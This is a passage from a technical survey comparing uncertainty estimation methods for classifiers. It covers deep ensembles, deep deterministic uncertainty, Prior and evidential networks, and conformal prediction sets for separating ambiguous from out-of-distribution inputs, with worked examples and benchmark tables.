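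Total uncertainty and disagreement perform similarly on many OOD tests because those tests contain very few ambiguous images. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) showed a difference between the two by adding strong noise to handwritten digits during both training and testing. They used characters from other alphabets as OOD inputs, and imitated an ensemble by using dropout to randomise repeated passes through one network. Adding noise reduced the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.584 for total uncertainty, measured by entropy, and from 0.993 to 0.791 for disagreement.

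### When the members agree

Training doesn't make the members disagree about a screwdriver. They all learn from the same photographs and may pick up the same shortcuts. If every member responds to pointed shapes with (0.99, 0.01), the disagreement is 0 and the screwdriver is scored like a sharp photograph of a cat. If every member gives (0.5, 0.5), it is scored like the blurred animal.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-O, a set of out-of-distribution photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet networks. The AUROC was only 0.555 for the disagreement among three ResNet-50 networks and 0.512 for their total entropy.

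Agreement is a bigger problem when the members share most of their layers. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods in *probly*, including an ensemble of ten last layers on top of one shared network. On far OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, disagreement among the last layers had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, while disagreement among ten separate networks had 0.928. If the shared layers give a screwdriver the features of a cat, every last layer receives those features. Dropout also takes less compute to train than a full ensemble, but with 100 passes it had an AUROC of 0.894, below the 0.912 of an ordinary single network.

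A different measure of disagreement can detect OOD inputs better with the same members. Suppose nine members give two classes the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and one gives (0.01, 0.99). The mutual information is 0.286 nats, less than half of the 0.637 for an even split, because averaging dilutes the effect of the one member that disagrees. The credal wrapper, one of the methods in the benchmark, instead records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. It then takes the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those limits. Here that difference is 0.637, as large as for an even split. This measure did better than mutual information in all four of the benchmark's main OOD comparisons, which covered near and far OOD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it is also more sensitive to one badly trained member.

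Starting from a pretrained network may weaken the separation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, added wrong labels to the training data, which should raise mainly the aleatoric part. They used networks with randomly sampled weights instead of a deep ensemble. They found that the two parts were more entangled with pretrained features than when they trained all the layers. They cite a concurrent study that found the same for deep ensembles.

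Toure and Stephens also split the members' disagreement into a share for each class, because a disagreement of 0.3 nats may involve two harmless classes or a harmless class and a dangerous one. Each class's share is roughly the variance of its probability across the members, divided by twice its mean probability. In a test on eye photographs of people with diabetes, deferring cases by the share from the serious grades of disease lowered their measure of missed serious cases by 34.7% compared with deferring by total disagreement.

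### Calibrating ambiguity and disagreement separately

How much an ensemble's members disagree depends on choices that builders usually make for other reasons. For example, training each member on a different random sample of the data increases disagreement. *JUCAL* points out that too much regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) usually makes an ensemble overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty.

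The standard remedy for badly calibrated probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides all the class sums by one constant. This raises or lowers both kinds of uncertainty together, so it cannot fix an ensemble that has too much of one and too little of the other. *JUCAL* uses two constants. If f_m holds the class sums of member m and f̄ is the average over the members, the adjusted sums are

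(f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)) / c₁.

A c₁ above 1 makes every member less confident, and a c₂ above 1 spreads the members apart. The method tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair that gives the highest probability to the true labels of a held-out set.

Suppose c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2. For a sharp image of a cat, two members have differences c − d of 4.7 and 4.5, which become 4.8 and 4.4, so their predictions hardly change. For a screwdriver, differences of 3 and −1 become 5 and −3, and the disagreement roughly doubles, from 0.28 to 0.58 nats. If the members agree exactly, c₂ multiplies a gap of 0, so the method cannot help identify a screwdriver that they all classify as a cat with equal confidence.

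On text classification tasks, *JUCAL* reduced the usual loss on the true labels by up to 15%. A calibrated ensemble of five could also outperform an ensemble of up to 50 with one temperature, which would save much of the computation needed to run it. These tests measure the quality of the combined prediction. They are weaker evidence of how well the method sorts inputs, because it chooses c₂ on ID data, and the best value there may not be best for detecting OOD inputs such as screwdrivers.

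### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, needs only one network. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, with a separate mean and covariance matrix. The density at a feature vector z is

q(z) = Σ_k q(z | class k) × (share of class k in the training data).

The unfamiliarity score is −ln q(z), and the ambiguity score is the entropy of the softmax output. The classifier uses them in order:

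1. If the density is low, the input is OOD, and the classifier ignores the softmax output.
2. If the density is high and the entropy is high, the input is ambiguous.
3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, the input is clear.

The order matters because softmax entropy can take any value far from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data could give the same OOD input low, medium or high entropy. The true class probabilities are also undefined for any input x that the source of the training data never produces. The probability of a class given x is the joint probability of the class and x divided by the probability of x, which in this case is 0 divided by 0. If the source never produces photographs of screwdrivers, such a photograph has no true probability of showing a cat, so there is no correct entropy to compare with the network's.

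The density cannot replace the entropy either. Mukhoti and colleagues created Dirty-MNIST to test both scores, again with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The densities of clear and ambiguous digits overlapped, since both are familiar. The entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but was unreliable on clothing.

The softmax layer is worth keeping even though the Gaussians also imply class probabilities, because the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie do not generally give the best class probabilities. In one toy example with 4% wrong labels, Gaussians fitted in the usual way assigned no ambiguity to a point in a noisy region. Keeping the softmax layer also lets the builder calibrate its probabilities without changing the density.

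### What spectral normalisation is for

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an OOD input the features of a known class. For example, Li, Lu and colleagues could not separate OOD dogs from cats because the network gave the dogs the features of cats.

DDU tries to prevent feature collapse by making the network roughly preserve distances between inputs. If the distance between two inputs is D, the distance between their feature vectors should lie between K_L × D and K_U × D, where K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

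Spectral normalisation helps with both limits. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix to keep the largest stretch below a chosen bound. DDU combines this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer stretches distances by at most a factor s, adding the input back changes a distance of 1 to between 1 − s and 1 + s.

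With s = 0.5, one such block keeps the distance between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. After ten blocks, the limits are about 0.001 and 58 times, so the guarantee is very loose. If s is 1 or more, the lower limit disappears. Hofman and colleagues set the bound to 6 for SNGP, a related method. Distances between photographs also depend on pixels, which may have little to do with what the photographs show. The evidence for spectral normalisation must therefore come mostly from experiments.

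The results on small images are encouraging. A residual network with spectral normalisation, trained on Dirty-MNIST, assigned non-overlapping densities to digits and clothing images. The densities overlapped for VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues then trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC for detecting inputs from three OOD datasets.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
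|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Feature density, DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Disagreement, five networks | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU, which uses one network, matched or slightly beat a score based on the disagreement among five networks. The five-network ensemble was a little more accurate as a classifier, at 96.6% against DDU's 96.0%.

Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity can help in active learning, where the model chooses which examples people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues gave each selection method a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by feature density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels. Choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, whose labels teach the network little.

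DDU's results are weaker on ImageNet. On ImageNet-O, its AUROC with ResNet-50 was 0.594, which was better than that of the ensemble's disagreement but still poor. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, DDU had an AUROC of 0.681 on near-OOD inputs, compared with 0.777 for an ordinary network.

One possible reason is that ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than the roughly 1,300 training images per class in ImageNet, so a separate covariance matrix for each class is hard to estimate. The matrices would also be hard to store, since a thousand of them have about 4.2 billion entries, while the network has about 26 million weights. Sharing one matrix among all the classes, as Lee and colleagues do, would reduce the number of entries to about 4.2 million.

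### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

An ensemble produces several sets of class probabilities for each input. A single network can instead output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, cat and dog, the distribution has one positive parameter for each class. The average predicted probability of cat is the cat parameter divided by the sum of both parameters.

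The parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). With (50, 50), about 95% of the distribution puts the chance of a cat between 0.4 and 0.6, which suits the blurred animal. With (1, 1), every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which suits the screwdriver. The entropy split also works here, with the spread of the distribution replacing the disagreement between ensemble members. It gives (50, 50) an ambiguity score of 0.688 nats and an unfamiliarity score of 0.005, while (1, 1) gets 0.5 and 0.193.

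Malinin and Gales called such networks Prior Networks. They separate data uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes and noise, from distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between a new input and the training data. A third source, model uncertainty, is uncertainty about the network's weights, which a single Prior Network does not measure.

An ordinary classifier already comes close to producing a Dirichlet distribution. If its logits are c and d, a Dirichlet with parameters exp(c) and exp(d) has an average prediction equal to the softmax output. But multiplying both parameters by ten leaves that average unchanged, and ordinary training depends only on the average. Training therefore does not determine the sum of the parameters, which is meant to measure unfamiliarity.

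Prior Networks learn the sum of the Dirichlet parameters by training on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. The target for each in-distribution example is a Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class. The target for each out-of-distribution example is a flat Dirichlet, which has parameters (1, 1) when there are two classes. The out-of-distribution examples can come from another dataset or from a program that generates inputs near the edge of the training data.

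In the noisy digit test, the Prior Network's differential entropy, a measure of how evenly the Dirichlet is spread, reached an AUROC of 0.998. Disagreement under dropout reached 0.791, though the dropout model was trained without OOD examples. Surprisingly, the same Prior Network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223, so it usually ranked noisy digits as more unfamiliar than the OOD characters.

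This may result from how the network learns from conflicting labels. Suppose half of the blurred animals are labeled "cat", with the target (101, 1), and the other half are labeled "dog", with the target (1, 101). The loss that Malinin and Gales used is lowest for a compromise of about (0.21, 0.21), which puts most of the weight near certain cat and certain dog. Its mutual information is about 0.46 nats, more than the 0.193 of the flat distribution for screwdrivers. Differential entropy still ranks the two correctly, because it is lower for the compromise than for the flat distribution. Later Prior Networks reverse the direction of the loss, which gives (51, 51) in this example and avoids the problem.

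The need for OOD examples is harder to avoid. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they are often unavailable. Even if some are available, a network trained on them may not recognise other kinds of OOD input. Adding a "neither" class has the same weakness.

### Vacuity and dissonance

Evidential networks also output a Dirichlet, but most of them train only on ID data. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the usual formulas. The evidence for a class is the exponential of its class sum, and the Dirichlet parameter is the evidence plus 1. If S is the sum of the parameters and K is the number of classes, then

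vacuity = K / S.

Vacuity, the unfamiliarity score, is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Dissonance, the ambiguity score, is high when there is plenty of conflicting evidence. For two classes, dissonance is twice the evidence for the less supported class, divided by S.

| Photograph | Evidence (cat, dog) | Dirichlet | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
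| Sharp cat | (98, 0) | (99, 1) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Blurred animal | (49, 49) | (50, 50) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Screwdriver | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These are the ideal values for a three-way sorter. The two scores can never add to more than 1, so an input cannot score close to 1 on both. A fox that is equally like a cat and a dog but very unlike the training data would get high vacuity and low dissonance.

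It is difficult to train a network to produce such values. The training loss rewards evidence for the correct class, and a penalty pulls other evidence towards 0, but neither applies to screwdrivers because the network does not see them during training. Since S is 2 + exp(c) + exp(d) for two classes, vacuity ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score from the same network, so any advantage over the energy score has to come from the training.

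Hein and colleagues' result on ReLU networks also applies here. If either class sum keeps rising as inputs move far from the training data, its exponential grows without limit and vacuity falls toward 0. The network then assigns overwhelming evidence to an input unlike any it was trained on.

Posterior Networks avoid this by setting the evidence for a class to the number of its training examples times the density of that class at the feature vector, so the evidence shrinks to 0 far from the data. The method depends on estimating the density well. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) found that such density models may do badly even with a moderate number of features.

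Hölle and colleagues train an evidential network for a narrower task, separating the pixels of known objects in driving scenes from those of artificially inserted outliers. The evidence lowers the network's confidence where training examples of either are scarce. Its false positive rate averaged 2.5% over five benchmarks, the lowest among the methods they compared. But the network needs outlier examples for training, and its score does not measure ambiguity between the known classes.

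### Whether the evidence means anything

Critics argue that evidential networks do not measure epistemic uncertainty at all. According to Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Bengs and colleagues (2022) required epistemic uncertainty to shrink as the training set grows and to vanish in the limit of infinite data. Bengs and colleagues concluded that evidential training does not meet these requirements. Shen and colleagues found an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs but reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

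Shen and colleagues show that several popular losses have the same ideal output. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the Dirichlet parameter for each class should equal

1 + (true probability of the class) / λ.

With λ = 0.01, the ideal output is (101, 1) for a sharp photograph of a cat and (51, 51) for the blurred animal. The parameters add up to 102 in both cases, whatever the size of the training set, so the total evidence for an ID input reflects the builder's choice of λ. In experiments, the epistemic scores stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. DDU responds more sensibly to additional data. On growing subsets of Dirty-MNIST, its feature density rose while its softmax entropy stayed about the same.

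The ambiguity score also depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the ideal output for the sharp cat photograph is (11, 1), and the photograph's data uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.25 nats, although its true value is 0.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. To measure epistemic uncertainty directly on an artificial problem, they drew 100 training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions varied. The ranges given by evidential networks differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no training data. Without the penalty, one common version of these networks became more and more certain as training continued.

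*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) also cites a 2023 proof that no loss function can make a network of this type represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. This is because each training example has one label, which carries no information about how much the prediction would have changed with a different training set.

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) offers one defense of the score. It accepts that the score does not vanish with more data, but argues that the score measures distributional uncertainty. This is reasonable for OOD detection, because a screwdriver should remain unfamiliar to the network however many cat images it was trained on. But it gives up the claim that the score shows how well the network has learned its own classes.

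Other papers change how evidential models are trained. Tang (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, argues that the usual penalty limits only the evidence for wrong classes, so the evidence for the correct class grows too strong, and proposes a loss that limits both. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* uses a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet and reports better calibrated epistemic uncertainty. A more basic problem is that evidential models often predict competitively only on relatively simple tasks. Pandey and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, attribute this partly to stalled learning and propose a way to reduce the stalling. These changes may improve results, but that alone does not answer the theoretical objection.

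Even supporters have doubts about the ambiguity score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes obtaining "pure" aleatoric uncertainty as an open problem, because a network's estimate also depends on how well the network has learned.

The best defence of evidential methods for sorting inputs is that only the ranking of their scores matters. Jürgens and colleagues accept that OOD detection needs only relative scores and suggest that this probably explains the methods' good results. A builder can set a threshold on held-out data without interpreting a vacuity of 0.02. But the ranking still has to be good, and in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the evidential ranking was worse than an ordinary network's.

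To give the Dirichlet a real meaning, Shen and colleagues propose training an ensemble, for example on different random subsets of the data, and then training one network to output a Dirichlet that matches the spread of the members' predictions. This process, called distillation, did better than the standard evidential methods at detecting OOD inputs and catching mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100. The final network takes little compute to run, but the method still requires training the whole ensemble.

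### Comparing the methods

Hofman and colleagues tested most of these methods under the same conditions. Their ensemble had ten members. For ImageNet, all ten started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them disagree less. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
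| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

These figures cover only the unfamiliarity score. On ImageNet, an ensemble of ten networks improved near-OOD detection by at most 0.023 over a single network, a small gain for ten times the computation. But the ensemble also made better predictions, and Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles to builders who need one method for several purposes. They suggest DDU when efficiency matters. The table supports that advice for CIFAR-10 but not for near-OOD detection on ImageNet.

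| Method | Training cost | Running cost | OOD examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M trainings | M passes | Not needed | All members may agree on an OOD input |
| DDU | One training, then fitting the Gaussians | One pass and a density calculation | Not needed | OOD features may fall among ID features |
| Prior Network | One training on ID and OOD data | One pass | Needed | May miss OOD inputs unlike the examples |
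| Evidential network | One training, repeated to tune the penalty | One pass | Usually not needed | Evidence depends on the penalty and can be high far from the data |
| Distilled ensemble | M trainings plus one | One pass | Not needed | Learns the members' disagreement only on the training inputs |

The two scores can come from different methods. Someone who already runs an ensemble can measure ambiguity by the average entropy of the members' predictions and unfamiliarity by the feature density of one member. The density score might detect a screwdriver that all the members classify as a cat, as long as its features lie away from those of real cats, and it adds little computation to that of the ensemble.

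## Prediction sets with several labels or none

A classifier can also give the three-way answer by returning a set of labels. The set {cat} marks a clear input, {cat, dog} an ambiguous one, and the empty set an OOD one. Conformal prediction, a general method for building such sets, can limit how often an ID input gets an empty set, whatever network or score the classifier uses.

### Reporting some of the classes

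Class-selective rejection is an older idea in which the classifier reports a subset of the classes. *A unified view of class-selection with probabilistic classifiers* (Le Capitaine, 2014) describes a rule by Ha that extends Chow's rule to such subsets. A set receives a penalty of E if it leaves out the true class, plus N for each class it contains. Adding a class of probability p lowers the expected penalty by E × p but adds N, so the best set contains every class with p above N/E.

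Suppose E is 10 and N is 1, so the threshold is 0.1. A blurred image of an animal with probabilities (0.55, 0.45) gets both labels, for an average loss of 2. The label "cat" alone would give an average loss of 10 × 0.45 + 1 = 5.5. A sharp image of a cat with (0.98, 0.02) gets only the label "cat", and so does an image of a screwdriver with (0.97, 0.03).

Another rule, by Horiuchi, adds classes in decreasing order of probability until it reaches a large drop. If four classes have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.13 and 0.12, Ha's rule keeps all four at a threshold of 0.1, while Horiuchi's keeps the first two if it stops at a drop of 0.2 or more.

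None of these rules returns an empty set, which would always be wrong under their assumption that one of the classes is right. *An Optimum Class-Rejective Decision Rule and Its Evaluation* instead proposes discarding classes that cannot be the true one. If the classifier judges each class separately, it can discard all of them, which leaves an empty set.

### Testing each class separately

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) builds its prediction sets from p(x|y), which measures how common an input x is among inputs in class y and can be low for every class. Most classifiers instead use the class probabilities p(y|x), which add up to one.

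The test for "cat" needs a score that rises as an image looks less like a cat, such as the distance from its feature vector to the nearest training cats. The classifier computes this score for the new image and for n held-out cats. The p-value is

p(cat) = (1 + number of held-out cats that score at least as high as the new image) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that the image is more unusual than almost every held-out cat. The classifier keeps "cat" if the p-value is above a chosen level α, then does the same for "dog" with held-out dogs. With 99 held-out images per class and α = 0.05, the results might be:

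| Photograph | Held-out cats at least as unusual | p(cat) | Held-out dogs at least as unusual | p(dog) | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 39 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 | {cat} |
| Blurred animal | 19 | 0.20 | 14 | 0.15 | {cat, dog} |
| Screwdriver | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | empty |

The p-values need not add up to one, so both can be high or both low. They are not the probabilities that the photograph shows a cat or a dog.

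At α = 0.05, each class needs at least 19 held-out images. The smallest possible p-value for a class with n held-out images is 1/(n + 1). With 18 images that is 0.053, so the classifier can never drop the class, and every input, including the screwdriver, gets at least one label.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the new image shows a cat and comes from the same source as the 99 held-out cats. The 100 images are then exchangeable (every order is equally likely), so the new image is equally likely to have any rank from most to least unusual. Its p-value for "cat" is 0.05 or less only if it is among the five most unusual, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only raise the p-value. The set therefore leaves out "cat" for at most 5% of cats, and the same argument applies to dogs.

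An empty set always leaves out the true class, so at most 5% of ID inputs get one. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution or the quality of the score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) bases the standard guarantee on exchangeability. It credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering the method in the 1990s.

The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. The true rate for any one set usually falls between about 1.7% and 10% with 99 images per class, and between about 3.7% and 6.4% with 999.

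Comparing each input with one class at a time also protects rare classes. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows that a guarantee averaged over all inputs can hide poor results on a small class. If 95% of inputs are cats, sets that always contain "cat" and never "dog" are right 95% of the time but wrong for every dog.

### What the guarantee does not cover

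The 95% guarantee covers all ID inputs together, so fewer than 95% of single labels can be correct. Suppose there are two classes, and half of the ID inputs get both labels while the other half get one. A set with both labels always contains the true class. If the sets leave out the true class for 5% of all ID inputs, those errors all occur among the single labels, and 10% of the single labels are wrong.

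The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply to OOD inputs. If the network maps an image of a screwdriver to features typical of a cat, the image's p-value for "cat" will be high. An OOD input is more likely to receive a label when there are more classes, because each class is another chance for it to be accepted. If 1,000 classes each accepted an independently chosen random 0.1% of OOD images, about 63% of the images would get at least one label.

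The guarantee holds if the proportions of cats and dogs change, since the classifier tests each class separately. It can fail if the cats themselves look different, for example because of a new camera. Prediction sets can also miss the true class too often on some images even when the average rate is correct. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mixture of 90% ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% corrupted ones. Standard conformal sets contained the true class at the intended average rate of 90%, but less often on images whose nearest neighbours the classifier often mislabelled. The paper's method did better on those images without making the sets larger overall.

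### Results on photographs

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet. They took 2,048 features per image from a pretrained network and estimated a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. Choosing the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72% of images, compared with 79% for the network itself. That is surprisingly good, given that they estimated each density without using data from the other classes.

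The prediction sets were less useful. When they contained the true class for half of the images, they averaged 2.7 labels, and 25% of the images got an empty set. Treating every empty set as a sign of an out-of-distribution input would therefore mean rejecting a quarter of ordinary photographs.

The OOD tests were small. All 100 images of random noise got empty sets at α = 0.01, which is a good result with so many classes, though noise is an easy case. Eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock got empty sets at α = 0.5, while an ordinary network put seven in classes such as "spider web" with probability above 0.5. A photograph of a boxing match, which is not one of the classes, got an empty set only once α reached 0.55. At that setting, the sets leave out the true class for about 55% of ordinary photographs.

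In another experiment, a network that classified faces as male or female was 96.3% accurate on one collection of celebrity photographs and 57.7% accurate on another with more varied poses. On the first collection, almost all of the conformal sets' errors were empty sets. On the second, many faces received both labels when α was low and none when α was high. Users can tell from either result that there is a problem, but get little help in labelling the faces.

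With separate tests, the builder can add a "fox" class by estimating one more density, without retraining the rest. This works only if the network already represents foxes differently from cats and dogs. Running a thousand density estimates on every image is also slow.

### BCOPS and the use of unlabelled inputs

Fitting a separate density to each class does not take into account which features distinguish the classes. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, show this with two classes that have ten features and differ only in the first, where their averages are 3 apart. If every feature of class 1 has variance 1, about 95% of its members have a squared distance below 18.3 from the class average. A typical member of class 2 has a squared distance of about 18 from that average, made up of 9 for the gap in the first feature and about 1 for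 each of the other nine. A cutoff at 18.3 therefore keeps the label "class 1" for roughly half of class 2, even though the first feature separates the classes well.

Their method, BCOPS, uses a score that compares each class with the unlabelled inputs the system has to classify. If f_k(x) is the density of class k and f_test(x) is the density of the unlabelled batch, the score is

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)).

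Here a low score means the input is unusual for the class. Suppose cats, dogs and screwdrivers each make up a third of the batch. In a region where only cats occur, f_test is a third of f_cat, so the cat score is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Where only cats and dogs occur and are equally common, the cat and dog scores are both 0.6. Where only screwdrivers occur, both scores are 0.

BCOPS does not need to estimate the densities. It learns each score by training an ordinary two-class classifier to tell members of class k from the batch:

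1. Split both the labelled examples and the batch at random into two halves.
2. For each class, train the two-class classifier on the first half of each.
3. Use it to score the second half of the batch and the class members in the second half of the labelled examples, then compute p-values as before.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The classifier never trains on the examples it ranks, so the guarantee still holds. Guan and Tibshirani compared three scores on the ten-feature example with α = 0.05, adding OOD inputs that were unusual only in the second feature.

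| Score | OOD inputs with an empty set | ID inputs with only the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the class | 46% | 57% |
| Probability of the class | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

The guarantee held about equally well for all three scores, which kept the true class for 94% to 97% of ID inputs. However, one score missed 80% of the OOD inputs, while another missed 16%.

BCOPS also detected attacks on a computer network well. The training data contained normal connections and two types of attack, and about 3.5% of the test data were other types of attack. BCOPS returned empty sets for 97.3% of these new attacks and gave the right label to 99.94% of the familiar connections. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified more than half of the new attacks as normal. On handwritten digits, with 6 to 9 left out of training, BCOPS was best at rejecting the new digits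 but slightly worse than class probabilities at labelling the familiar ones.

The unlabelled batch can also help estimate the share of OOD inputs, which affects the choice between labelling, referral and rejection. Suppose 80% of cats get cat scores above some value, and no dogs or OOD inputs do. If 24% of the batch scores that high, cats make up 0.24/0.8 = 30% of it. If a similar calculation gives 60% for dogs, the remaining 10% are OOD. Guan and Tibshirani solve the equations for all the classes together, which allows for overlap between known classes. But they assume no OOD inputs fall in the chosen regions. Any that do will count as cats or dogs, making the estimated OOD share too low.

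The main drawback of BCOPS is that it needs a batch of test inputs. A classifier that receives one photograph at a time has no batch to compare with the training photographs of cats, and the first screwdriver it receives will not have affected its training. Some applications can collect inputs for a day and then sort them together, but a driverless car has to classify each input immediately.

### How much the score matters

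Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, compared density sets, BCOPS and their own method, GPS. Like BCOPS, GPS uses unlabelled test inputs, but for each class it searches directly for the region that contains the fewest of these inputs while leaving out few known members of the class. They tested the methods on handwritten digits, with 0, 6, 8 and 9 as the known classes, and on speech sounds, with "sh" as the unseen class. The target was to include the true class in the prediction set 99% of the time.

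| Method | New digits with an empty set | Labels per known digit | New sounds with an empty set | Labels per known sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 3% | 2.69 | 25% | 2.33 |
| BCOPS | 47% | 1.47 | 68% | 1.84 |
| GPS | 65% | 1.26 | 98% | 1.46 |
| GPS with feature selection | 72% | 1.15 | 96% | 1.41 |

The density method did very badly on known digits, giving them an average of 2.69 of the four possible labels. Wang and Qiao used 256 raw measurements per input, so densities might do better on the features of a trained network. With feature selection, the coverage of GPS fell to 97% for one of the digits, below the target of 99%, because GPS does not compute conformal p-values and lacks their exact guarantee.

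A simple distance can beat BCOPS when it suits the data. In *MMDCP*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of simplified Mahalanobis distance as Soni and colleagues, but convert it into a p-value for each class, which avoids the faulty "joint" distribution. They treat an input as an outlier if its set is empty, clear if the set has one label, and ambiguous if it has several. In a simulation with four classes and 1,000 features, their method gave every OOD input an empty set. BCOPS gave empty sets to 88% of the OOD inputs with random forests and to none with logistic regression, which draws a flat boundary.

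The simulated OOD inputs were centred on one of the known classes but much more spread out, which favours a distance-based score. This arrangement probably also explains why logistic regression failed, since a flat boundary cannot separate a class from points that surround it. The paper proves the exact guarantee only for a version that uses the true averages and variances. The practical version estimates them from the same examples it ranks, so its guarantee holds only for large samples. Estimating them from separate training images would restore the exact guarantee.

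### Why softmax-based sets are different

Many conformal classifiers give each label y the score 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the network's softmax output. They keep every label whose probability reaches a threshold set on held-out data. Sadinle and colleagues prove that, with the true class probabilities, such sets have the fewest labels on average for a given coverage. But the size of a set does not show whether an input is clear, ambiguous or out-of-distribution.

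Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of at least 0.6 for 95% of held-out images, so the threshold is 0.6. The sharp cat, with (0.98, 0.02), gets {cat}. The blurred animal, which is ambiguous, has (0.55, 0.45) and gets an empty set because neither label reaches 0.6. The screwdriver, which is out-of-distribution, has (0.97, 0.03) and gets {cat}, the same set as the sharp cat. With a less accurate network, the threshold might be 0.3. The blurred animal would then get both labels, as it should, but the screwdriver would still get {cat}.

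Hechtlinger and colleagues make the same point for any number of classes. A softmax-based set is most likely to be empty when all the classes are equally probable, which is when it should contain all of them. Sadinle and colleagues treat empty sets mainly as a defect, and propose either filling them with the label from an ordinary classifier or gradually lowering the thresholds until no set is empty. Both methods give every OOD input at least one label.

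*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) uses softmax-based sets to classify the spectra of short-lived objects in the sky, such as supernovae. At α = 0.10, 89% of ID spectra got a single label, but so did 77.5% of OOD spectra, for which every label was wrong. At α = 0.20, 40% of OOD spectra got an empty set, and the other 60% still got at least one label. The paper interprets an empty set as a strong sign of an unknown class, but some of these sets may have been empty because the probability was divided between known classes.

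### Allowing for a new class

If an input's class is absent from the labelled data, no set of known labels can contain its true class. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the usual coverage falls accordingly. If half of the inputs belong to such classes, the sets can contain the true class at most half of the time, even if the target was 90%.

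Their remedy is to add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every class not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they use a p-value that closely resembles an old estimate of the probability that the next specimen observed will belong to a new species. If many labels have appeared only once, the next label is more likely to be new. When M of the n labelled examples have a label that appears only once, the p-value for "this is a new class" is

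(M + 1) / (n + 1).

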